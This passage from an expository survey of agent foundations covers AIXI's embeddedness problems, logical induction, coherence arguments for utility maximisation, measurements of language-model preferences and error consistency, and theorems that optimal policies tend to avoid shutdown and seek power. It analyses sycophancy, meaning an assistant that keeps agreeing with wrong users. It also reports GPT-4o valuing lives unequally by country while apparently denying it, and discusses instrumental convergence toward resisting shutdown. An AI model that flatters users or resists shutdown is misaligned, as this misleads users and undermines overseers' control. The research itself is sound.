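3 + 0.9 · 1 = 3.9.

The error arises because the formula assumes that the agent will take the best action at every later step, so a faster computer would still calculate 12.

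AIXI can represent the damage to some extent. One of its hypotheses is that the environment ignores the agent's choices once the chips are gone, and under that hypothesis the trade is worth 3.9. But both hypotheses predict the same percepts until the robot makes the trade, and afterwards it can no longer act on what it learns. Wyeth thinks an agent like AIXI could learn from smaller incidents, in which it notices that its arm has done something other than what it chose. He suggests that pain evolved in animals to deal with the same problem. This seems plausible for damage that happens a little at a time, but not for an accident that is fatal the first time.

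### How an agent can prove itself out of five dollars

An agent's knowledge of itself also causes problems. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If it already knows it will take the $10, it can't calculate the expected value of taking the $5 in the usual way, because it would have to divide by the probability of taking the $5, which is zero.

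An agent that reasons by proof can do even worse. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y" in which x is greater than y. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

Suppose P has a proof that the agent can find. The agent then takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove this about itself. Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So P has a proof, and an agent with enough time finds it and takes the $5. The agent would have taken the $10 if it had too little time to find the proof.

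No trained system chooses actions this way, and the result depends on the order in which the agent looks for proofs and on what it does when it finds none. The more general worry is that an agent may reject an action because of a belief it would test if it took that action. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior traps AIXI in a similar way.

### When every hypothesis is false

An agent inside its environment cannot store a complete, detailed model of it. A robot would need all of its memory to describe the contents of that memory, leaving no room to describe anything else. So realisability fails unless the world has a short description.

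Other agents can make realisability fail even for an agent with infinite memory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which proposes a framework for learning among several agents, points out that a world containing a second AIXI is not among AIXI's hypotheses. Those hypotheses are environments that a program can approximate from below, and AIXI is harder to compute than any of them. Theorems that assume realisability therefore don't apply when two AIXIs interact.

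A coin is enough to show what a Bayesian agent does when all its hypotheses are false. The coin is fair, but the agent considers only two possibilities, that the probability of heads is 0.3 or that it is 0.8, and gives them equal weight. After 100 flips with 50 heads, the odds in favour of 0.3 are

(0.3 · 0.7)⁵⁰ / (0.8 · 0.2)⁵⁰ ≈ 800,000 to 1.

The weight goes to 0.3 because its KL divergence from the truth is about 0.09 per flip, against 0.22 for 0.8. After 100 flips, the agent can still favour 0.8 by chance. This happens if there are 57 or more heads, which has a probability of about 10%. After 1,000 flips, the probability that it favours 0.8 is only about one in 15,000.

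Before the first flip, the agent's averaged forecast was 55% heads, which is nearly right. After 100 flips it is usually close to 30%, so learning has made the forecast worse. If someone then offers a bet that costs 60 cents and pays $1 on tails, the agent expects to gain 10 cents each time but loses 10 cents on average. It can't learn from its losses that the coin is fair, because they can only move weight from one false hypothesis to the other.

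Demski and Garrabrant point out that a Bayesian mixture's total log loss still can't be much higher than that of any of its hypotheses, and here the gap is at most one bit. But the 0.3 hypothesis itself loses about 0.126 bits more per flip than the truth, or 126 bits over 1,000 flips. AIXI's predictions likewise keep up with those of any computable predictor even if the world is not computable, but the known optimality results for its actions all require realisability.

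How much this matters depends on how far the best available hypothesis is from the truth. If the agent considered every bias from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01, it would be off by at most about 0.01 in the long run. A large neural network can represent many possibilities, so its best approximation may often be good enough. The danger is that the world has features that none of the agent's possible models captures. For example, if each flip depended on the agent's last forecast, a finer grid of coin biases would not help.

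### Beliefs that confirm themselves

In the coin example, the agent's choices had no effect on the flips. Usually an agent's actions help determine what data it sees, and a false belief can then produce the evidence that sustains it. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use this idea to explain sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. In their framework, which comes from economics, an agent with policy π comes to believe the models θ that minimise

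Σₐ π(a) · KL(Q(·|a) ‖ Q_θ(·|a)),

where Q(·|a) is the true distribution of consequences of action a and Q_θ(·|a) is the model's version. The agent then takes the action that looks best under those beliefs. An action is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if taking it leads to beliefs that recommend taking it again.

As an illustration, suppose an assistant wants approval and has only two models of how often users approve:

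| | Approval when it agrees | Approval when it corrects the user |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 30% |
| Model B | 40% | 80% |
| Truth | 70% | 85% |

An assistant that always agrees gets 70% approval, which fits model A much better than model B. After 100 replies, the typical odds in favour of A are nearly six million to one. Under A, agreeing is the best action, so the assistant keeps agreeing and never finds out that correcting people would get 85% approval. An assistant that starts by correcting people comes to believe model B and keeps correcting them.

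If the true model were among the hypotheses, experimenting at any fixed rate would eventually lead the assistant to abandon model A. Here it is not, and an assistant that corrected users in 10% of its replies would still settle on A, because A's advantage on the other 90% outweighs its large error on the corrections. The assistant would abandon A only if corrections made up at least about 19% of its replies. Changing the rewards might not help either, because an assistant that never corrected anyone would not find out even if users approved of every correction.

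Xu and colleagues conclude that developers need to shape what a model can believe as well as what it gets rewarded for, and they report that experiments on six model families matched their predictions. But the theorem connecting learning to these equilibria is a limit result. It assumes a Bayesian learner whose beliefs settle on the best-fitting models and whose actions become optimal given those beliefs. It is unclear how well this describes a language model whose parameters stay fixed after training. A model that had only learned agreeable habits from human ratings would also be sycophantic, so we can't conclude from the behaviour alone that a false world model causes it.

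### Prices on sentences

An embedded agent might know the exact laws of physics and still be unable to calculate what they imply. A textbook Bayesian never has this problem, because it is logically omniscient. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates how strange this is with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2. Under the laws of probability, a statement is at least as probable as any statement that implies it, so the Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, before calculating anything.

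An obvious remedy, starting with a rough prior over mathematical statements and updating it whenever someone proves a theorem, leaves the agent without a correct hypothesis, because no computable probability distribution agrees with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. Demski and Garrabrant report that the agent's beliefs swing back and forth instead of approaching reasonable values.

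Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices instead. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, the reasoner posts prices and a slow process of deduction adds theorems to a list. Traders can buy and sell shares at the posted prices. A trader is efficient if it can work out its orders for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

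Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50 and from then on gains 50 cents a day without limit. In general, a trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings can rise without limit but can never fall below some fixed amount. To calculate this value, one considers every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that is consistent with logic and the theorems proved so far.

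This definition also covers sentences that nobody can prove. Suppose neither φ nor ψ has a proof, but "φ or ψ" is a theorem. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 in total, and they are worth at least $10 once "φ or ψ" has been proved.

A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. The main theorem is that for any process of deduction, a program can compute the prices of a logical inductor. The program combines the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and looks for prices at which this trader has nothing to gain. Such prices exist because traders must respond continuously to prices. Without this rule, the sentence "my price is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, because everyone would buy at 49 cents, when it is true, and sell at 50 cents, when it is false. If a trader's orders change gradually with the price, there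 is a price in between at which it neither buys nor sells.

Most of the useful properties can be proved by imagining a trader who would profit if the property failed. For instance, prices converge because if a price kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60, a trader could keep buying low and selling high for ever. In the limit, the prices form a consistent probability distribution that gives every theorem a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0.

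A logical inductor also learns to anticipate proofs. If a very slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, the price on day n of "the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n" approaches $1, even if no general proof of this exists and the program would not finish running on that input until long after day n. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, the price on day n of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

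None of this guarantees a sensible price on any given day. Garrabrant and colleagues write that a logical inductor learns "in a timely manner", meaning that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches the right value, with no limit on how long this takes. They also prove that a logical inductor remains one after any change to its prices on finitely many days. A market could therefore price "1 + 1 = 3" at 99 cents for its first billion days and still meet the criterion, much as Geyer's estimator equals 42 until the sample reaches ten billion.

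The criterion limits the traders' computing time but not the reasoner's. With ten sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10²⁰ possible price lists to search. Restricting the criterion to faster traders would make the reasoner faster but worse at spotting patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm also doesn't choose actions or decide which calculation to do next.

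*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a companion paper to *Logical Induction*, calls logical induction "a partial solution", which seems fair. The method shows that a computable reasoner can improve its mathematical beliefs without ever being omniscient and without a true hypothesis to start from. But it doesn't establish how good those beliefs will be by the time someone needs them.

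### Moving the agent inside

Reflective oracles are meant to address the problems caused by the boundary between agent and environment. If two agents try to predict each other by simulation, neither ever finishes, because each simulation contains another one. In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replaced simulation with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle themselves.

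This would normally lead to a contradiction. A program could query the oracle about whether the program is more likely to print 1 than 0 and then do the opposite, making either answer wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this by answering "yes" or "no" with equal probability. The program then prints 1 exactly half the time, and the rules allow either answer in a tie.

One can build a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are programs with access to such an oracle. The agent is then a program of the same kind, so its hypotheses include a world that contains a second copy of it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider this approach excellent and perhaps underrated. One advantage is that a program can approximate some reflective oracle by making guesses that converge to it, although nobody could tell from the guesses how close they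 were. The agent still needs unlimited computing power and knows all the consequences of its beliefs, and it is unclear how it would treat an opportunity to improve itself.

Wyeth and Hutter also analyse a more direct repair, which they call joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's distribution to actions and percepts together, as one sequence, so the agent must also predict its own actions. They test it on an environment where each percept simply copies the last action. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably certain that the next percept will be a copy, even though a person would spot the pattern almost at once.

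Solomonoff's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing. Rescaling them to add up to exactly 1 partly fixes the failure, because the predictor then learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Whether something similar holds for environments that involve chance is an open question.

Wyeth and Hutter proved a narrower failure of joint AIXI than researchers had often assumed. In their proof, an adversary chooses the harmful action sequences, which are uncomputable. Joint AIXI's own policy might never produce such a sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it would behave well in reasonable environments.

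Self-AIXI, a design from 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It plans only one step ahead and predicts what it will do after that. In the example with the chips, such an agent could in principle predict that it would press buttons at random after the trade, and so arrive at 3.9 instead of 12. It would still need evidence about what happens without the chips. Self-AIXI's guarantee also assumes that an optimal policy is among those it considers, which is another realisability assumption. Reflective oracles can provide a set of policies for which this is true.

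In 2012, Orseau and Ring went furthest by treating the agent as only a group of bits in the computation that runs the universe. This approach seems to include every problem of embeddedness, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can reveal much about intelligence.

### Where language models stand

Within a single conversation, a language model is fairly similar to Alexei. It receives text and returns text, and nothing the user types changes its parameters. Over longer periods, the separation between the model and the world weakens, because developers train new models partly on conversations with earlier ones, so a model's answers can become training data for its successors. People also act on those answers, which changes the world that later training data describe. The model is part of that world and much smaller than it.

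Tools weaken the boundary even within a session. An agent that can run commands on the computer hosting its scaffolding can delete its own notes or stop its own process, much as the robot pulled out its chips. The model's parameters are usually stored on other machines and would survive, but the agent would lose its work and could not continue the task.

Wyeth accepts that AIXI is not a model of a self-improving system, but argued in 2026 that the way AI is developing makes the objections about embeddedness less pressing. Some critics had imagined an AI that rewrites itself and needs to prove it can trust the result, which Löb's theorem makes difficult. So far, self-improvement has looked more like faster software engineering. Wyeth also considers pretrained networks quite close to the black-box predictors that the theory describes, and their standard training does not address embeddedness.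 He adds that humans managed for thousands of years while thinking of the mind as separate from the physical world.

This is good evidence that developers can build capable systems without a theory of embedded agents, but weaker evidence that theorems about dualistic agents apply to those systems, because a system can cope with being embedded in ways that no theorem describes. Wyeth notes that reinforcement learning produces a policy without explicit planning for developers to inspect, so they may be able to see less than the theory implies. The comparison with humans is only partly reassuring, because natural selection worked through countless fatal accidents before people became good at avoiding them. The developers of an agent that runs its own servers may be able to tolerate only a few.

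## Perfectly coherent agents

AIXI maximises reward because Hutter defined it that way. According to a long-running argument in AI safety, any agent will behave more and more like a maximiser of expected utility as it becomes more capable, however its developers built it and even if nobody defined its goals. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and expected utility is the expected value of that number. If this is true, the perfect maximiser is the limit that trained systems approach, and theorems about maximisers may eventually describe those systems well.

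### Four axioms and a theorem

The argument starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. In the table, pX + (1 − p)Z is a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The statement of the axioms follows *There are no coherence theorems* (Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, 2023).

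| Axiom | What it requires | An agent that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X | Neither ranks a jewelled egg against a lost wedding album nor finds them equally good |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples |
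| Independence | If X is better than Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z is better than pY + (1 − p)Z for any p between 0 and 1 | Prefers an apple to a banana, but would rather toss a coin for a banana or a cherry than for an apple or a cherry |
| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse | Refuses every gamble that could end in death, however small the chance |

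An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U such that the agent prefers X to Y exactly when E[U(X)] > E[U(Y)].

For example, suppose an agent that satisfies the axioms likes apples best and cherries least. We can set the utility of an apple to 1 and that of a cherry to 0. If the agent is indifferent between a banana and a lottery with a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of a cherry, the utility of a banana must be 0.7. These utilities let us predict new choices. A coin toss between a banana and a cherry has an expected utility of 0.35, and a lottery with a 40% chance of an apple and a 60% chance of a cherry has an expected utility of 0.4, so the agent will prefer the second.

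### The money pump

No utility function fits an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, because U(apple) would have to be greater than itself. Suppose this agent has an apple and will pay 1 to swap any fruit for one it prefers. It pays 1 to swap the apple for a cherry, 1 to swap the cherry for a banana, and 1 to swap the banana for an apple. It now has an apple again but has lost 3. Philosophers call this a money pump, and a hundred rounds of it would cost the agent 300.

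The agent has followed a dominated strategy, which means that another available strategy was better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Here, it could have kept its apple and its money. The argument from capability to utility maximisation generalises from such cases:

1. Sufficiently capable agents avoid exploitation and other dominated strategies.
2. Avoiding dominated strategies requires coherence, meaning preferences that satisfy the axioms.
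3. A coherent agent acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function.
4. So we can model sufficiently advanced AI systems as expected-utility maximisers.

People who make this argument usually then infer that such systems will have goals in the ordinary sense, seek power, and resist changes to those goals.

Only the step from coherence to a utility function is a theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result does not cover exploitation. Other results concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs. An agent that gives both rain and no rain a probability of 60% would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, so it would pay $1.20 for a certain $1. It can stop these losses by correcting its probabilities, whatever its preferences about fruit. Thornley reviewed the results that AI safety researchers had called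 coherence theorems and found none that proves an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies.

Some defenders consider this a dispute about terminology. They use "coherence theorem" for any result showing that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour must have some kind of consistent structure. That is a reasonable use of the term, but the argument still needs a reason to expect each of the four axioms to hold, and money pumps provide such reasons only under further assumptions.

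Even the fruit example depends on such an assumption. Suppose the agent knows it will get exactly these three offers. It can work out that trading the cherry away would eventually leave it with an apple, which it likes less than the cherry. So it buys the cherry, refuses the next trade, and loses only 1, although its preferences are still cyclic. Philosophers have therefore looked for money pumps that work even on agents that know every offer in advance. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives one for each axiom, but according to Thornley, those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness.

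### Preferences with gaps

An agent can lack a preference between two options without finding them equally good. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out. An agent with such a gap will still choose something if it has to, so the fact that it chooses does not show that its preferences are complete. Thornley tests for a gap by making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar.

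In a money pump for completeness, the agent can keep the album or give it up for a later choice between the egg and the same album with a page torn out. It prefers the intact album to the torn one, but has no preference between the egg and either version of the album. It might give up the album, since it doesn't prefer the album to the egg, and then take the torn album, since it doesn't prefer the egg to that. It would end up with something worse than it started with.

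The agent can avoid this by following the rule "never choose anything worse than an option I have already turned down", which leads it to take the egg. Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent choose against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the rule excluded the torn album and the only remaining option was even worse than the torn album. By transitivity, that option would also be worse than the intact album, so an agent that looked ahead would never have given up the intact album for a choice between those two options.

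So an agent can avoid these losses without complete preferences, and therefore without being an expected-utility maximiser. But the rule requires the agent to remember what it turned down, and an AI agent that has lost that record could still take the torn album. The proof doesn't show that trained systems will have gaps in their preferences or follow the rule. Both the money pump and the rule that avoids it concern an idealised agent that knows every future offer, and a deployed agent that loses money may simply not have foreseen an offer.

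In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to expected utility as a standard for rational agents. They argue that people's values cannot always be compared on one scale, that rational agents need not obey the theory, and that the theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable. For example, an agent that wanted as many wedding albums destroyed as possible could satisfy every axiom. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, and negotiated by the people affected.

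### A utility function for a twitching robot

Even if every advanced system did maximise expected utility, this might reveal very little about it. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, constructs a utility function for any policy whatsoever. For every history h and action a, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

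The policy earns 1 at every step, and any policy that departs from it earns less. A robot that only twitches is therefore a perfect utility maximiser, even if it doesn't want anything in the ordinary sense. The same is true of the fruit trader, which earns 1 for each trade that loses it money.

The construction works because it assigns utility to whole histories, including the agent's own actions. If utility depended only on how much fruit and money the agent had at the end, going round in circles would clearly be a mistake. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function must be limited in this way just because the system is intelligent.

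Defenders reply that training supplies the reason. Developers reward results, so a system that runs in circles scores badly, and training tends to remove the habit. This is a good reply for systems trained on long tasks with clear results. But it adds the premise that the system cares about outcomes, which comes from how people build AI, not from any theorem about coherence. Shah agrees that nobody would deliberately build a superintelligent twitching robot, and he expects a system that explicitly represents and maximises a utility function to pursue goals most of the time. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that his argument is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

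### Coherence as a pressure

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker claim that coherence arguments make goal-directed behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also combines an expected tendency towards coherence with Shah's point that coherence is compatible with any behaviour. This weaker claim is less vulnerable to the objections, but it no longer establishes how close a given system will come to the ideal.

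The pressure might be weak. The philosopher Adam Bales questions the premise that advanced AI will avoid exploitation, at least in the sense the argument needs. An exploitable agent may never meet anyone who exploits it. If a cycle that costs 3 came up once in a million decisions, it would cost 0.000003 per decision on average, and checking every decision for cycles could easily cost more. Shah also notes that an agent might leave such a fault alone because fixing it isn't worth the effort.

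The pressure to be coherent also doesn't determine what the agent will end up wanting. The fruit trader can break its cycle by reversing any one of its three preferences. Depending on which one it reverses, its favourite fruit will be the apple, the banana or the cherry. All three results are perfectly coherent, so which one the agent reaches must depend on something else, such as its training history.

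### Measuring stated preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested how closely the preferences of language models fit a utility function. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They gave 23 models pairs of these events and asked which event each model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" or "B". They repeated questions with the options in both orders to estimate how often each model preferred one event to the other.

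They fitted these frequencies with a model in which the utility of each event x varies normally around a mean μ(x) with standard deviation σ(x):

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If two means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the better event should win about 76% of the time.

The fit improved with the size of the language model, and cycles became rarer as scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, went up. If a model chose at random, 25% of triples would form a cycle. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. But one cycle is enough for a money pump, and 500 events form about 20.7 million triples, so a rate of 1% would still mean about 207,000 cycles.

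More capable models also gave lotteries values closer to the average utility of their outcomes, even when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with a future election. In open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. With ten options, choosing at random would give that answer 10% of the time, and a perfect maximiser would give it every time.

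Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. They have strong evidence that stated preferences become more orderly with scale in the models they tested, which date from early 2025 or before. Their evidence for completeness, which they measured by how confidently a model chose between events, is weaker. A model that can answer only "A" or "B" cannot report that it finds two options incomparable, and its confidence does not show how it would choose if one option became slightly better. Averaging over both orders of the options can also hide an inconsistency. A model that always answered "A" would seem indifferent between everything, although its choice depended entirely on the order.

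Preferences can also vary with the form of the question. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from many separate choices that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They add that the model may deny favouring any country if asked directly. A single utility function fitted to the separate choices does not predict that denial.

Their results on time suggest that coherence can rise in one respect while falling in another. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums 1 to 60 months later. An agent that discounts exponentially, by a constant factor each month, never changes its mind merely because time has passed. But GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, and the answers of larger models fitted hyperbolic curves better and exponential ones worse than those of smaller models.

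Suppose an agent divides the value of a payment n months away by 1 + 0.2n. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,100 in a month, which it values at about $917. But it prefers $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, because it values them at about $306 and $294. It might pay a fee today to secure the later payment and another fee a year from now to reverse that choice. Mazeika and colleagues did not observe such reversals, because one of the sums was always available immediately, and they left models with inconsistent answers out of the main analysis. Still, the larger models ranked events more consistently while moving away from the discounting rule that would keep their choices consistent over time.

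### Measuring inconsistent failures

A system with orderly preferences can still act erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail in the same way each time or in a different way each time. They divide a model's error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance,

and define error-incoherence as variance divided by error. Suppose two thermostats should keep a room at 20 degrees. One always settles at 23, and the other settles at 17 or 23 with equal probability. Both have an average squared error of 9. For the thermostat that always settles at 23, all of this is bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other is right on average, so all of its error is variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

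Hägele and colleagues generally took at least 30 samples per question from models that included Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance (error-incoherence). Difficult questions lead to longer reasoning, which might explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared the longer half of the answers to each question with the shorter half. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy.

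The results for model size are less clear. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy questions became more consistent, while those on the hardest questions became somewhat less consistent, though this trend was noisy. In an artificial task, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimiser stepping towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance.

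Variance can make up a growing share of a model's error even as the model becomes less erratic overall. Suppose bias² is 1/N and variance is 1/√N, where N is the model's size relative to some starting point. At N = 1, the total error is 2 and error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 50%. At N = 10,000, the total error is about 0.01, almost 200 times smaller, but error-incoherence is 99%. As N grows without limit, error-incoherence approaches 100% and the total error approaches zero.

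*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes this objection with the example of a model whose variance is 0.001 and whose bias is 0.000001. Such a model would count as almost completely incoherent but could still be very good at pursuing a harmful goal, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. The critique also notes that error-incoherence in Google's Gemma 3 models fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest group. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the "Hot Mess" paper's authors, replied that a model with so little bias would put people in a much better position, and that he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligent systems.

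In another reply, the research team conceded that they had studied only the consistency of errors across samples, and that some of their writing had overstated what this implied for alignment. A model's error rate is a separate matter from whether its errors within one attempt point the same way. A model that cannot recover from mistakes must fail at only about 0.07% of steps to complete half of its 1,000-step tasks, even if all its remaining failures are random. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that error-incoherence groups together failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

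A commenter on the critique suggests separating absolute coherence from relative coherence. Absolute coherence is the ability to combine many things, while relative coherence is how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could. Google can do far more today than when it had fewer than ten employees, but its parts probably work together less well relative to what is possible. On this view, a system could become more dangerous as its absolute coherence grows, even if its relative coherence falls.

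Some inconsistency is also easy to remove. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If bias² is 1 and variance is 4, averaging 16 answers reduces the variance to 0.25 and error-incoherence from 80% to 20%. This works for an exam question, but not for an action that an agent can't undo, such as deleting a database.

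Most of these tasks had agreed correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives were not meaningfully wrong for them. The measurements are therefore little help in predicting what happens when developers train a system towards the wrong goal. In that case, the researchers expect the difference between the training objective and the intended one to account for most of the error as models improve. Greater capability would then remove the random failures and leave a system that consistently does what its developers trained it to do instead of what they wanted.

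## Power-seeking theorems about optimal policies

If developers know that a system will consistently pursue some goal, but not which one, they may still be able to predict part of its behaviour, because some means are useful for many ends. Money, for example, helps both people who want to travel and people who want to build hospitals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that intelligent agents with very different final goals would probably pursue some of the same intermediate ones, a claim known as instrumental convergence. The usual examples are staying in operation and acquiring resources, either of which could bring an AI system into conflict with people. Power-seeking theorems are attempts to turn this argument into mathematics.

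### Counting reward functions

An agent stands at a fork. If it stops, it enters a shutdown state for good. If it continues, it reaches a junction where it can choose between a library and a workshop, and it stays in whichever it chooses. The three final states pay 10, 5 and 0 per step in some order, and the agent cares only about the reward it ends up with. There are six possible orders:

| Shutdown | Library | Workshop | Best first action |
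|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Stop |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Stop |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Continue |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Continue |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Continue |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Continue |

The optimal policy continues in four of the six cases because two of the three final states are reached by continuing. If 999 of 1,000 final states were reached that way, continuing would be optimal in 99.9% of cases.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, generalised this count to any environment with finitely many states and actions. They start from an arbitrary reward function and consider all its permutations, the reward functions that assign the same numbers to the states in a different order. One action "tends to be optimal" compared with another if, whatever the starting function, at least as many permutations favour it as favour the other. "Most" can therefore mean exactly half,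 though under a slightly stronger condition the second action does not also tend to be optimal compared with the first.

The proof takes each permutation in which stopping is best and swaps the rewards of the shutdown state and the library. The library then has the highest reward, so continuing is best. The swap never turns two different permutations into the same one, so continuing is best under at least as many permutations as stopping is. The argument requires that the options available after one action include a copy of those available after the other, up to a relabelling of the states.

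Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

Power(s) = ((1 − β)/β) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the best achievable value from s, and E is an average over reward functions. The formula subtracts the current reward R(s) because the agent can no longer change it, and the factor in front converts a discounted sum into an average per step. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. The junction has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such numbers. With nine final states to choose from, its power would be 0.9.

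An action that leads to more power can be less likely to be optimal. In a small environment that Turner and colleagues construct, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The first action is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

The count of four in six is also a limit. An agent with β = 0 would compare only the shutdown state with the junction, and each has the higher reward in half of all permutations. The main theorem about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. Such agents tend not to end up in any particular final state. One such state could be a spot in a room where a robot can idle for ever, but the robot can also pass through that spot and leave again. It can't leave the shutdown state, so to avoid ending up there it must never enter it.

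### Decision-makers that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. They consider any procedure that uses a parameter, such as a reward function, to choose between two sets of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if permuting the parameter can always change a choice of A into a choice of B. If n different permutations do this, and their results never coincide, then at least n times as many parameters lead to B as to A. At the fork, n is 2, which gives the four cases against two.

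Many decision procedures "tend to seek power" by the theorem's definition. An agent that always chose the worst outcome would also continue in four of the six cases. An agent that ignores rewards and picks a final state at random also qualifies, in a sense, since it continues with probability 2/3 under every reward function. An agent that always stops does not qualify. The theorem is therefore very general, but an agent can meet the definition without wanting anything.

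The results of these theorems depend heavily on how outcomes are grouped. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions. For an agent that maximises only its immediate reward, at least four times as many reward functions favour one of the other four actions as favour moving down. The same is true of any other single action, such as jumping. Shutdown differs only in that it permanently rules out every other outcome.

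Turner and Tadepalli argue that more powerful training will be easier to retarget by changing the reward function. They speculate that such training may eventually produce agents that take power from people, but this is not part of the theorem.

### Three gaps

Optimality is the easiest assumption to relax, at least at the fork. Suppose the three rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent always gets a reward within 0.1 of the best available. It then has to continue for about 57% of reward functions and has to stop for about 24%. For the remaining 19%, the two actions are close enough that it may take either. If continuing led to 999 possible final states, the agent would have to continue for about 90% of reward functions. Most reward functions therefore still require continuing when the agent makes small errors, but a trained system may make much larger ones in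 an unfamiliar situation.

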